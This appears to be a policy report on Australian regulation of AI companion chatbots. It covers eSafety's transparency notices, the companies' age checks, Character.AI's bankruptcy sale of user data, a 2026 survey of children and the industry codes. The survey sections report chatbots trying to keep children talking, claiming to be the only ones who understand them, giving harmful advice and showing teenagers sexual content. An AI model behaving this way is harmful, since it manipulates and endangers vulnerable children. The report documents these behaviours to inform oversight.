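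Readers also have to rely on eSafety's summary, which contradicts itself about Nomi's output checks and is unclear about whether Chai offered help with self-harm. If eSafety had published the companies' full answers with the sensitive parts removed, readers could probably have settled both points themselves.

Nearly all the data is global, so nobody can tell how many of the CSEA reports that Character.AI confirmed came from Australia. Global answers can also hide whether a safeguard worked for Australians. eSafety's report credits Character.AI with directing users to help when they mentioned self-harm. But in a September 2025 staff briefing, part of eSafety's *LOG 152 Document Set* (2026), officials noted that the company's pop-up sent people to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, an American crisis line that has since been renamed. The public report does not specify which service an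 Australian teenager would have seen.

In the briefing, officials also said that the child had to opt into Character.AI's parental controls, a detail eSafety left out of its public summary. A parent who read only the March report would have learned that the controls existed, and might have assumed they could turn them on without the child opting in.

eSafety also gave Character.AI advance warning, sending it a draft notice and a list of likely questions before a meeting planned for 23 September 2025. The company therefore had some time to improve its practices before the reporting period ended on 30 September, the date for which eSafety asked it to count its safety staff and describe its age checks. There is no sign that it did, and a week or two would not be long enough to change much.

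The delay of nearly six months between the end of the reporting period and publication on 24 March matters more. The notice process made part of it unavoidable. But a parent who took the findings to describe the services in March would have been wrong about at least three of the four.

In a November 2026 statement marking her ten years in the job, Inman Grant argued that company policies and assurances alone cannot establish whether safeguards are effective, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. She wanted regulators to have the skills and powers to examine the systems themselves. Her argument also applies to her own office's March report.

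### What each company changed

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The company called this and its other new measures "extraordinary steps", according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). Under-18s could keep their accounts and use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

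It is unclear when Character.AI's ban on chat for under-18s took effect in Australia. eSafety's guide to the service, *Character.AI*, gives 25 November 2025 as the date from which under-18s could no longer chat, but its March report says the company removed chat for Australian under-18s in early 2026. Character.AI may have made the change in the United States first and in Australia later. PiunikaWeb (2025) found that the new age checks were at first limited to the United States, and that users in New Zealand, Canada and Brazil had noticed no change. Character.AI told eSafety that it introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026.

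Character.AI first uses account data it already holds to check whether a user is an adult. If the data indicates that they are, the user doesn't have to do anything. A user flagged as possibly under 18 can dispute this by taking a selfie. If the selfie check fails, they can upload an identity document to Persona, an outside supplier, and Character.AI says it never sees the document. Giella reports that in 2026 the company also announced better referrals for users who express thoughts of self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users.

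**Chai** told eSafety that "as of March 8th, 2026" it did not provide free access in Australia. Australians could still download the app but needed a paid subscription to chat. Chai also listed improvements to its user-reporting system, along with the model that redirects messages about self-harm and CSEA material.

**Nomi** committed to "implementing further age assurance functionality", but eSafety's account gives no date or method. eSafety wrote in its press release that "some" of the companies had improved their age assurance, but on the evidence it published, only Character.AI had introduced new age checks, and Nomi had promised some. Nomi did add a hidden safety instruction to every companion after September 2025, but that change is unrelated to age.

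**Chub AI** blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025. When eSafety published the report in March, it still described Chub AI's website as unavailable in Australia.

### Whether the notices caused the changes

In its press release, eSafety called these changes positive developments and said they had happened since the companies received the notices. That timing is wrong for Chub AI, because by eSafety's own account the block came about two weeks before the notices.

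| Change | Timing | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Chub AI blocks Australia | 15 days before the notices | Earlier discussions with eSafety |
| Character.AI announces end of under-18 chat | 13 days after the notices | US lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry |
| Character.AI checks ages in Australia | Early 2026 | Its US age checks; Australian codes due on 9 March |
| Chai ends free access in Australia | By 8 March 2026 | Australian codes due on 9 March |
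| Nomi promises age checks | By 24 March 2026 | Australian codes in force from 9 March |

Chub AI may still have been influenced by the prospect of a notice. eSafety was already discussing the Expectations with the company when it withdrew, and eSafety had sent Character.AI a draft notice in advance. If Chub AI received a draft too, it would have known that it was about to face detailed questions about safeguards it mostly lacked. This is only a guess, because the briefing that mentions Character.AI's draft does not mention Chub AI. Either way, eSafety's attention seems a likelier cause of the withdrawal than the formal notice.

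Most of the pressure on Character.AI came from the United States. In the same briefing, officials noted the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and the second wrongful death suit against the company, filed recently by the parents of Juliana Peralta. The chat ban also applied outside Australia, and the company began its age checks in the United States. An Australian notice sent 13 days before the announcement is unlikely to have caused a change of that size.

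The Australian age checks are harder to explain, because eSafety raised several things with the company at once. For the September meeting, officials prepared to tell Character.AI about both the notice and the new age-restricted codes, which would require the highest-risk services to check ages. The codes carried large penalties for ignoring a direction to comply, while the notice only required answers. If either led Character.AI to extend its checks to Australia, it was more likely the codes.

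JanitorAI, another character chat service, was not among the four companies, but it announced that it would check Australian users' ages from 24 April 2026. It cited the Age-Restricted Material Codes and the fines for breaking them, and said it had chosen age checks over blocking the whole country. So the codes could produce this kind of change without a notice. Chai's statement is also consistent with a response to the codes, as it concerned only Australia and was dated the day before most of the remaining codes took effect.

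The notices may have contributed in a smaller way. Character.AI told eSafety about its Australian age checks, and Chai told it about free access, during the final consultation before publication. A company that knows it is about to be named in a critical report has good reason to announce a change. The Government meant the system to work this way, though the companies might equally have made the changes for other reasons and mentioned them when eSafety asked.

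### Whether the changes work

There is little direct evidence that the changes keep children out. Character.AI's weakest point may be the first stage of its age check, which infers a user's age, because a child mistaken for an adult never has to show a face or a document. The Australian Government's trial did not measure how often age inference is wrong. Character.AI has an advantage over most services because it has years of conversations to learn from, but a 16-year-old who writes like an adult could still get through.

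Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, conceded to The Verge that someone could always get around any age check and said the aim was better accuracy, not perfection, according to an article copied in techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. Character.AI already stopped users from changing their age after sign-up or opening a new account with a different one. These rules help only if the company can tell that the new account belongs to the same person.

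Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families who sued, called the chat ban a "good first step" in a statement to Fortune (2025). She objected that Character.AI had not explained how it would check ages or protect privacy, and that it had not considered how suddenly losing a companion might affect children who depended on it. She pointed out that the features that create dependence remained in place for adults. A teenager who loses access may also move to one of the many other companion chatbots.

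Chai's subscription is a barrier to children without their own money, but it is not an age check, since a teenager with a gift card or access to a parent's app-store account could pay. App stores might do more to keep children out. Apple announced in February 2026 that it would tighten age checks for downloading apps rated R18+ in Australia, which would help if Chai's app has that rating.

Chub AI made the most complete change by withdrawing from Australia, since a service that blocks a country does not need to work out which users are children. Users can get around the block with a VPN, which Chub AI had recommended to Australians.

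### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep running while it reorganises or sells what it owns. In a December article for Futurism, Harrison Dupré (2026) attributes the failure to a platform that cost more to run than it earned and to large legal fees.

The company decided to sell its assets at auction. According to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Disney was the stalking horse, the opening bidder whose offer sets the minimum price, for a limited set of assets, mainly a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports the company's statement that Disney would get no access to user data. The app, models, accounts and chats were in a separate package.

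Within two days of the filing, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions on the handling of user data. The company then circulated a 48-page draft contract for bidders that contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company one day old, as opening bidder for the second package. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The draft agreement neither required the bidder to keep the existing privacy protections nor restricted how it could use or pass on the data afterwards. According to Brinsa, the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without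 asking users again.

Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal its investment strategy. The judge approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

### The objection to selling the chats

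By 20 November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, and it filed an objection to the sale. The attorneys general argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and chats users wrote as minors. They also argued that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards required by state consumer protection and companion chatbot laws. California's attorney general said the company had promised users it would not sell their data.

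The package covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, though these figures closely match those in Kentucky's earlier lawsuit and may be out of date. Hong reports that, besides the chats, it included IP addresses, location data and the internal risk scores Character.AI gave to users it flagged.

The attorneys general also wanted the court to exclude the models trained on sensitive data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, explains why deleting the chats might not be enough. A model can retain personal details from its training data, and people can sometimes extract them. Even if nobody does, the company has already turned the conversations into a product it can sell.

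There are precedents for going further. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission ordered WW International and its Kurbo weight-loss programme to destroy specified data and any models built with data from children under 13. The Commission made a similar order against the photo app Everalbum over biometric data. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how Character.AI had built its models. The argument against a pause is that a companion service loses value quickly if its users leave, which would leave less money for its creditors. The US Trustee appointed a privacy ombudsman on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction.

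### The December auction and under-18s' data

The company held the auction on 1 December and announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney won its licence and some legal claims for $20 million. Immersive Holdings LLC would buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs collapsed.

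Character.AI denied that the deal was a sale of user data. It said the buyer would keep the service running and would receive adults' accounts, characters and chat histories so that they could keep using it without interruption. It said it would not transfer under-18s' accounts or data. The company put no geographical limit on this promise, so it should cover Australian teenagers too.

The promise meets one of the coalition's main demands, but it may not cover many of the conversations children had. A user who confided in a companion at 15 and has since turned 18 now has an adult's account, and the company did not say it would remove the older chats. A child who gave a false date of birth also counts as an adult unless the age checks have caught them. Until late 2025 the service took users' word for their age, so there could be many such accounts.

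Character.AI did not say in its announcement whether it would delete the under-18 data that stays behind. It also did not mention removing the influence of children's chats from its models, which it had fine-tuned on users' conversations. Smirks and Pangs' purchase includes those models.

As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved either sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete both deals around 31 December. Smirks and Pangs has said it will maintain the service's safety and privacy standards, but the company did not specify in its announcement whether that includes the Australian age checks or the ban on chat for under-18s.

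## The August 2026 survey of children who use AI companions and assistants

eSafety surveyed Australians aged 10 to 17 in early 2026 and published the results in August. It found that 8% of respondents had used an AI companion and 78% had used an AI assistant. Half of the assistant users had used one to get personal advice, find company or talk about their feelings. Among users of companions or assistants, one in five reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. Like most of the survey's results, that last figure combines companions and assistants, so it doesn't measure how common these interactions were on the four companies' services.

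### How eSafety ran the survey

*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,950 children who took the online survey between 2 February and 4 March 2026. The children came from a commercial panel, a pool of people who have agreed to receive survey invitations. The panel company, Octopus Group, reached each child through a parent, who consented and answered some questions about the child.

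eSafety set quotas so that the sample would match the population on age, gender, state, type of location, local socio-economic advantage, Indigenous identity and language. It then weighted the answers to correct the differences that remained. Children who spoke a language other than English at home, for instance, made up 14.4% of respondents but 18.6% of the population, so their answers counted for a little more.

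The children picked the tools they had used from a list and could add others. eSafety's researchers classified each tool as a companion or an assistant according to how its maker marketed it. They left out home assistants such as Alexa and tools with a single function, such as image generators.

The survey closed five days before the Age-Restricted Material Codes for AI services took effect, so it cannot show whether the codes have worked. It also came after Chub AI left Australia, and perhaps after Character.AI stopped Australian under-18s from chatting. Some children who had "ever used" a companion had therefore lost access to it by the time they answered.

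### How many children had used each service

ChatGPT was the most widely used service, with 70% of children having used it, followed by Gemini and Copilot with 20% each. Character.AI was the most popular companion at 5%, while Anima AI and Chai had 2% each. Anima AI's maker had not received a transparency notice, though more of the children had used its app than had used Nomi or Chub AI. In the previous four weeks, 4% of children had used a companion and 65% had used an assistant.

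Six of the 11 companions that Herbert and colleagues list, including Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, had adults-only terms of use when the researchers checked in March 2026. About 2% of the children had used at least one of the six. The survey did not establish whether these children had got around an age check or had never faced one. For Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, the companies' own answers about their age checks make it more likely that the children had never faced one.

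In its March report, eSafety previewed the survey and put the figure for Chai at 1%, but the August figure is 2%. Herbert and colleagues don't explain the change, which could be very small. The rounding boundary is 1.5%, or about 29 children in this sample, so a slight adjustment to the weights could have moved Chai across it.

### The estimate of 200,000 children

eSafety estimated that about 200,000 Australian children had used a companion. It got there by taking 8% of the roughly 2.5 million children aged 10 to 17 in the 2021 census. The same calculation gives about 100,000 who had used one in the previous four weeks.

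If eSafety had drawn its sample at random from all Australian children, the usual formula would give this 95% margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,950) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

The true share would then probably lie between 6.8% and 9.2%, which is about 170,000 to 230,000 children.

But the formula accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and the panel consists of parents who chose to sign up for surveys. Quotas and weights can correct the mix of ages or postcodes, but not differences that nobody measured, such as how relaxed a family is about technology. Of the parents who took part, 87% had used an AI assistant themselves. If the panel has too many families who are comfortable with AI, the 8% may be too high.

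The estimate may also be too low. Herbert and colleagues warn that children may not have reported using companions, either because other people disapprove of it or because they wanted to hide it from a parent. A larger panel would reduce the calculated margin of error but not either problem. The population figure was about five years old. 200,000 is a reasonable rough estimate, but the range of 170,000 to 230,000 looks more exact than the survey allows.

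### Who used companions most, and what parents knew

Companion use was higher among teenagers, children with a disability and sexually diverse teenagers (including those who said they were gay, lesbian, bisexual or still working it out). eSafety's definition of disability includes neurodivergence and diagnosed mental health conditions.

| Group | Had used a companion | Children in the group |
|---|---|---|
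| Aged 10 to 12 | 6% | 754 |
| Aged 13 to 17 | 10% | 1,196 |
| No disability | 7% | 1,447 |
| Any disability | 12% | 488 |
| Diagnosed mental health condition | 17% | 150 |
| Heterosexual teenagers | 8% | 918 |
| Sexually diverse teenagers | 27% | 96 |

The two highest figures each represent only about 26 young people. Even in a random sample, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for children with a mental health condition and 9 for sexually diverse teenagers. Both groups probably had higher use than their peers, but the survey can't show by how much. About 13% of teenagers declined to give their sexuality, perhaps because the survey reached them through a parent.

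The reasons are uncertain too. Herbert and colleagues suggest that sexually diverse teenagers may turn to companions because they know few people like themselves offline. Children with a mental health condition may look for support from a companion, or heavy use may make some of them feel worse. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. These children could suffer the most harm if a companion fails to offer help when they mention self-harm.

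Of parents whose child had used an AI assistant, 85% knew about it, compared with 43% of parents whose child had used a companion. Only 5% of parents had ever tried a companion themselves. Familiarity seems to help, since 87% of parents who had used an assistant themselves knew about their child's use of one, compared with 55% of those who had not. Parents who had never heard of Character.AI could make little use of its parental controls. Parents in general may know even less than these figures suggest, because every parent surveyed had agreed to let their child answer questions about AI.

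### Harmful interactions and sexual content

Of the 1,539 surveyed children who had used an AI companion or assistant, 20% reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. Adults posing as children had previously shown what some companions would say to a teenager.

| Type of interaction | Share of users | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling behaviour | 13% | Trying to keep the child talking (8%); claiming to be the only one who understood them (5%) |
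| Mean or unfair remarks about a group | 9% | About girls or women (5%); about people with a disability (4%) |
| Harmful advice | 6% | Approving of something that might hurt the child (4%) or upset or hurt someone else (4%) |
| Bullying or hate towards the child | 6% | Name-calling or mean remarks (4%) |
| Sexual content or nude images, teenagers only | 7% | A nude image (4%); a chat about kissing or sex (4%); a sexual image or video (3%) |

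These experiences vary widely in seriousness. A chatbot might count as trying to keep a child talking whether it ends every answer with another question or begs the child not to leave. A chat about kissing falls into the same category as pornography. Herbert and colleagues did not know whether the teenagers had asked for the sexual content, and they point out that exploring sexuality is a normal part of growing up. A service that gives pornography to a 14-year-old who asks for it has still failed to protect them, but sending a sexual message unprompted would be a different kind of failure.

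The 20% who reported a harmful interaction were about 308 children, and only about 156 children in the sample had used a companion. Even if all 156 had had a harmful interaction, about 150 of the 308 would have used only assistants. So at least roughly half the children who reported a harmful interaction must have had one with an assistant.

The same reasoning doesn't work for sexual content. The 7% represents about 73 teenagers, and about 120 teenagers had used a companion, so all of the 73 could have been companion users, or none of them. The sample also had far too few users of Nomi, Chub AI or Chai to support any conclusions about harm on those services.

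Thirty-one percent of sexually diverse teenagers reported a harmful interaction, compared with 16% of heterosexual teenagers, though the 31% figure comes from only 86 users. eSafety found no significant difference by age or disability.

Just over half of the children did not know whether the tools they used had a way to report upsetting content, and 16% said that none did. Among those who had experienced a harmful interaction, only half knew of a reporting option on any of their tools. Children who don't know of a reporting option are unlikely to use one, which is another reason not to treat the small number of user reports that Nomi and Chai confirmed as a sign of safety.

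### How the chatbots made children feel

Most users (85%) said a chatbot had made them feel something positive at least some of the time, and 47% said one had made them feel something negative at least some of the time. These figures are poor measures of benefit and harm. For example, the most common negative feeling was confusion (36%), which a chatbot could cause by explaining algebra poorly. More worryingly, 14% had felt unsafe or uncomfortable.

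The positive feelings children reported are also a mixed sign. Three-quarters of users had felt informed, which is the intended effect of a homework tool. But 62% had felt reassured or proved right, and a chatbot can produce that feeling by agreeing with a child who is wrong. Feeling liked, valued or accepted, which 45% reported, might comfort a lonely child but might also make it harder to stop using the chatbot.

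Of the children who had felt something negative, 63% had told a real person at least once, and 46% had told the chatbot. Teenagers were less likely than younger children to have told a person.

Among users, 32% had also shared personal or sensitive information with the chatbots, not counting names and birthdays, which a service might require at sign-up. A fifth had shared photos of themselves or their friends, and 12% had shared things they had told nobody else.

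### Assistants used as companions

The survey's most important result for regulators is that children used assistants for many of the purposes that companies advertise companions for.

| Share of users who had used the tool for | Assistants | Companions |
|---|---|---|
| Any personal or social purpose | 50% | 45% |
| Advice on health, a situation or another personal matter | 46% | 28% |
| Talking about feelings or challenges | 20% | 23% |
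| Social purposes, such as chatting about interests, role play or flirting | 28% | 43% |

Herbert and colleagues label the companion figures as coming from the 77 children who had used a companion for personal reasons. That can't be right, because each of those children would appear in at least one of the last three rows, so the rows would add up to at least 100%, and they add up to only 94%. The figures make more sense as percentages of all the companion users, about 156 children. They are still rough, and the children may also have been embarrassed to admit why they used a companion, which could be why fewer than half reported a personal purpose.

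"Personal" here covers anything from a question about a sore knee to an expression of despair, and in its March preview eSafety had called all of these uses "companion-type purposes". Fewer children were looking for a relationship. Among users of companions or assistants, 29% gave connection or support with a personal matter as a reason for using the tools, and about 5% wanted company or to feel less lonely. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, asked a similar question later in 2026 and found that 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026).

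Far more children use assistants than companions for personal purposes, because assistants have so many more users. Half of the 78% who had used an assistant had used one this way, which is 39% of all children, or nearly a million. The equivalent for companions is under 4%, or about 90,000. More teenagers probably used assistants than companions even for flirting and romance, although companion users were about four times as likely to report it.

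Personal use often began some time after a child first tried ChatGPT. Of the children who had talked to it about personal things, 9% did so from the start, 34% after a few uses and 35% only after many. *Who's Raising Our Children—Parents or AI?* (Leaver, 2026) describes this as a drift from practical to personal purposes. The timing fits that account, though the published results don't show what these children first used ChatGPT for. Leaver also states that 54% of Australian children use AI for personal and social reasons, but that figure is a share of users, equal to about 43% of all children.

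### Surveys in the United States and New Zealand

Much of the gap between the 8% in Australia and the 72% of American teenagers who had used a companion comes from the surveys' different definitions of a companion. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) told respondents that companions could include ChatGPT or Claude if they used them as companions. eSafety classified tools by how they were marketed, so it counted ChatGPT as an assistant even when a child treated it as a friend. If every Australian teenager who had used a companion or an assistant for a personal purpose counted as a companion user, the share of teenagers in that group would rise from 10% to about half.

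Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organisation, ran into the same problem in *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). Only 2.6% of its 1,202 respondents aged 13 to 24 had used a companion in the previous six months, but 30% had used AI for personal advice or emotional support. Netsafe suggests that its companion figure may be so far below the American one because its respondents were young, but 96% of them were aged 13 to 17, the same range as in the American survey, so the definition of a companion is a likelier reason. The sample was also self-selecting, and three-quarters of it came from Wellington and Auckland.

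Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is a newer American survey and a better match for the Australian one. It covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 who, like the Australian children, took part through their parents. In March 2026, when the survey was done, two-thirds had used a chatbot. Of the children who used any AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, while 22% of users in Australia had chatted about feelings or challenges. This gap may not reflect a real difference between the countries, because the American survey was worded differently and counted AI summaries in search results as AI.

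The two surveys are closer on harm. In the American survey, 17% of chatbot users had seen something that they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. Most children would still take a personal problem to a person first (56% to an adult and 32% to a friend), while 5% would go to a chatbot.

### What the overlap means for rules on companions

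A rule that applied only to products marketed as companions would miss most of the personal conversations children have with AI. It would also give companies a reason to change their marketing rather than the product. Herbert and colleagues expect the distinction between companions and assistants to become less meaningful, and they caution that their labels don't reflect a service's legal status. According to eSafety, the Australian codes also cover some generative AI services that are not companions.

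Most of the companions in the survey were for adults only, so an effective age check would keep children out of them, but only one of the nine assistants, Claude, had an 18+ rating. ChatGPT allows 15-year-olds, so checking for adults would not help a 15-year-old who talks to it about being depressed, whose safety depends instead on how the chatbot replies.

Stricter rules on companions may still be justified. Their users were more likely to role-play, flirt or spend time with the chatbot, which are the uses most likely to lead to sexual content or dependence. The risk also depends on more than the number of children affected, since one long romantic role-play could do more damage than many questions about a rash. The survey doesn't show how much riskier companions are, because eSafety did not publish rates of harm for each type of tool.

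A duty to direct a child in crisis to help would be as useful on an assistant as on a companion, whereas limits on romantic role play matter mainly on services that offer it. The American survey found that 61% of children who had discussed their feelings with AI had never received information from a chatbot about where to find mental health support. Many may not have needed it, but the figure was still 52% among those who felt lonely at least some of the time.

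Making assistants refuse all personal conversation would be a mistake, because some children tell a chatbot things they won't tell an adult. In a study of almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18, 18.7% of those who had experienced online sexual abuse had told an AI about it, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026). Only 13.2% had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. The researchers wanted AI tools to give victims a way to report the abuse, which a chatbot can't do if it ends the conversation when the subject comes up.

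## Binding rules and their enforcement, March to December 2026

Since 9 March 2026, eSafety has been able to enforce codes that require high-risk companion services to check that their users are adults. By 6 November it had taken three actions under these codes, none against a named companion service. On 25 November Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which, unlike the codes, also deals with chatbots that make children emotionally dependent on them.

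### Which code applies to a companion

The Age-Restricted Material Codes cover different parts of the online industry, such as search engines, app stores and social media. They share a set of general rules, published as eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025). If several codes could apply to a service, the company follows only the one closest to the service's main purpose.

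A companion with its own app or website normally comes under eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025). The code's generative AI rules apply to any service that lets users produce content with a machine learning model and could generate at least one of five restricted kinds of content. A service is exempt if its controls make that risk immaterial. According to a note in the code, the definition of these services can include companions. It can also include assistants, because it doesn't depend on how a company markets its product.

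The five restricted kinds of material are:

- **online pornography**, which mostly means sexually explicit images and video
- **high-impact sexually explicit material**, which describes sexual activity
- **self-harm material**, which encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or an eating disorder
- **high-impact violence**, meaning shocking images of violence or gore that are real or presented as real
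- **violence instruction**, which encourages or explains how to kill or seriously injure someone.

A written sexual scene would usually belong to the second category. None of the five categories covers a companion that begs a child not to leave or claims to be the only one who understands them.

eSafety's *Social Media Services (Core Features) Online Safety Code* (2025) applies to companions built into social media, and its *Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code* (2025) applies to those built into messaging, dating and gaming services. The companion rules in these two codes are narrower because they apply only to a feature "designed to simulate personal relationships", meaning friendship or romance. They would not cover an assistant that answers questions inside a messaging app, although the same assistant might be covered if it had its own app.

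### How a service gets its risk tier

The company itself rates the risk that Australian children will use its service to generate each kind of restricted material. The rating puts the service in one of three tiers for that kind, so a companion chatbot could be in Tier 1 for sexual material and Tier 3 for violence. A service whose main purpose is to generate one of these kinds of material is automatically in Tier 1 for it.

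| Risk that children will generate the material | Tier | What the service must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Check ages before giving access to the service or the material |
| Moderate | 2 | Check ages, or block the material, test the models regularly and fix what fails |
| Low | 3 | Neither |

When rating the risk, the company must consider whether it allows the material, what people mainly use the service for, how many of its Australian users are children and what safeguards it has. It must plan the assessment in writing, use people with relevant skills and record its reasons. Companies had until 9 September 2026 to complete their first assessment, unless they put themselves in the top tier before the codes took effect.

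A company that only asks for a date of birth doesn't know how many of its users are children, and it has a commercial reason to assume there are few. The codes offer some protection against this. eSafety can ask for a company's rating and the reasons for it. The code's criteria determine the correct tier regardless of that rating, so a service that wrongly puts itself in Tier 3 can still breach the rules for Tier 1.

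### When a service must check ages

In eSafety's March press release, which Medianet (2026) also carried, Commissioner Inman Grant said the codes required companion services to protect children either by preventing the restricted content or by checking ages. Only a Tier 2 service has that choice. A Tier 1 service must check ages where this is "technically feasible and reasonably practicable". However, a Tier 1 company can get the same choice if it removes explicit chat and blocks it well enough to move its service into a lower-risk tier.

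The general rules list acceptable ways to check whether someone is at least 18:

- matching the user to photo identification
- estimating age from a face
- checking a credit card
- using a digital identity wallet
- asking a parent to confirm the user's age
- using AI to estimate age from other data
- relying on a check that another party, such as an app store, has already done.

Asking users their age is not acceptable by itself, and neither is banning children in the terms of use. A company must also test how well its age checks work over time, but it isn't automatically in breach if some children get around them.

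Under these rules, Character.AI's check looks acceptable in principle, since it estimates age from account data and then offers a selfie or document check to users who dispute the result. Chai's paid subscription is less clear, because the list includes credit card checks but not subscriptions. When eSafety published its report, Nomi had promised further age checks but not introduced them. If it still offered sexual role-play after 9 March without checking ages, it was the most exposed to enforcement of the three companies that remained in Australia.

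Until 9 September 2026, a company with reasonable grounds for missing a requirement of the codes, such as the need for major engineering work, could avoid a breach by showing eSafety that it was working towards compliance. Nomi's promise may have helped it during the codes' first six months, but a promise alone would not help it afterwards.

### What the codes require when a user is in crisis

Inman Grant also said that the codes require companions to provide crisis and mental health information, according to eSafety. Under the code for standalone apps, a Tier 1 service must have a place for safety information that tells Australians how to contact counselling and support services, but a help page could satisfy this. The code suggests pop-up notices as one way to make users aware of the information but does not require them.

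In March, eSafety criticised Nomi, Chai and Chub AI because they did not direct users to help when self-harm came up in a conversation. A company could apparently meet the information requirement by adding a page of helpline numbers, without fixing that problem. It would still have to deal with a companion that encouraged self-harm, but a reply that ignores a user's distress would not count as self-harm material.

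Services in the top two tiers must also let users report restricted material, have access to enough skilled staff, and tell eSafety about technical changes that significantly affect the risk to children. A small company can meet the staffing rule by hiring outside moderators. eSafety can also demand a report on compliance, but not before March 2027.

### An example: an app that allows explicit chat

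The company behind an imaginary companion app for adults lets users switch on explicit chat, asks them only for a date of birth, and bans its companions from encouraging self-harm.

1. **The code.** Users talk to a model and not to each other, so the app comes under the code for designated internet services. The app permits explicit chat, so the company can't argue that the risk of generating it is immaterial.
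2. **The tier for sexual material.** Children can easily get in and turn on the switch, which makes the risk high and puts the app in Tier 1. If explicit chat were the app's main purpose, Tier 1 would be automatic.
3. **The age check.** The company can check everyone at sign-up or only those who turn on explicit chat. A date of birth is not enough in either case.
4. **The tier for self-harm material.** Suppose that the filters catch most encouragement of self-harm but miss some of it, and the company rates the risk as moderate. The app is then in Tier 2 for this material.
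5. **The choice for self-harm material.** An age check at sign-up would satisfy this requirement as well. If the company checks ages only at the explicit-chat switch, children can use the rest of the app, so it must also block self-harm material, test its models and fix any failures.

For a small company, one age check at sign-up is therefore the simplest way to comply. It covers all five kinds of material, so the company doesn't have to build a separate filter for each. But an adults-only companion could comply with these age-check rules while leaving its models' output unfiltered, and the gaps that eSafety found in output checks at Chai, Nomi and Chub AI would not necessarily breach those rules. Without output filters, a child who got past the age check or an adult at risk of suicide would have no further protection.

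### Sexual material about children

A company that checks its users' ages still has duties on CSEA material, because the Unlawful Material Codes and Standards protect both adults and children. The standard for websites and apps would therefore require the imaginary app to have safeguards against this material even if all its users were adults.

eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material)* (2024) also lets the Commissioner require documents about a company's risk assessments. A separate section deals with notifying eSafety of changes to features that can generate high-impact material. These powers give eSafety a way to look behind a company's claims, although a risk assessment is still the company's own account of its service.

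eSafety had used this standard against an AI company before it sent the four transparency notices. On 2 September 2025 it gave a formal warning to the provider of several "nudify" services, which use AI to turn photographs of real people into fake nude images. eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025) classed them as high-impact generative AI services, the same legal category that can include a companion. According to eSafety, the services had advertised undressing "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option.

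eSafety later reported that its action in late 2025 had led three widely used nudify services, probably the same ones, to leave Australia. A new owner then relaunched them with compulsory age checks and other safety measures.

### The directions of May and June 2026

eSafety's first action under the Age-Restricted Material Codes for a systemic failure was also against a nudify service. eSafety (2026) gave the provider 14 days to introduce stronger protections. The company was based in Argentina, and its service received nearly 40,000 visits a month from Australia. eSafety had tried to contact it soon after the codes began but got no reply, so the company could hardly claim the leeway for those working towards compliance.

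The direction, dated 19 May, concerned the service's failure to check users' ages before letting them generate or view pornography. If the company ignored the direction, eSafety could seek a civil penalty or order search engines to stop listing the service. Delisting may be more useful than a penalty against a foreign company that doesn't respond to eSafety.

eSafety issued a second direction on 16 June for the same two failures. Its *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026) put the service in Tier 1 and gave the provider until 16 July to comply. eSafety withheld the provider's name, but nothing it published suggests that the service was a companion chatbot.

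These directions matter for companions because the first failure breached a rule that also applies to Tier 1 companions. But both cases concerned pornography, which is much easier to identify than a sexual conversation, so they give little indication of how eSafety would decide whether a romantic role-play was explicit enough to need an age check.

### The unnamed service of 6 November 2026

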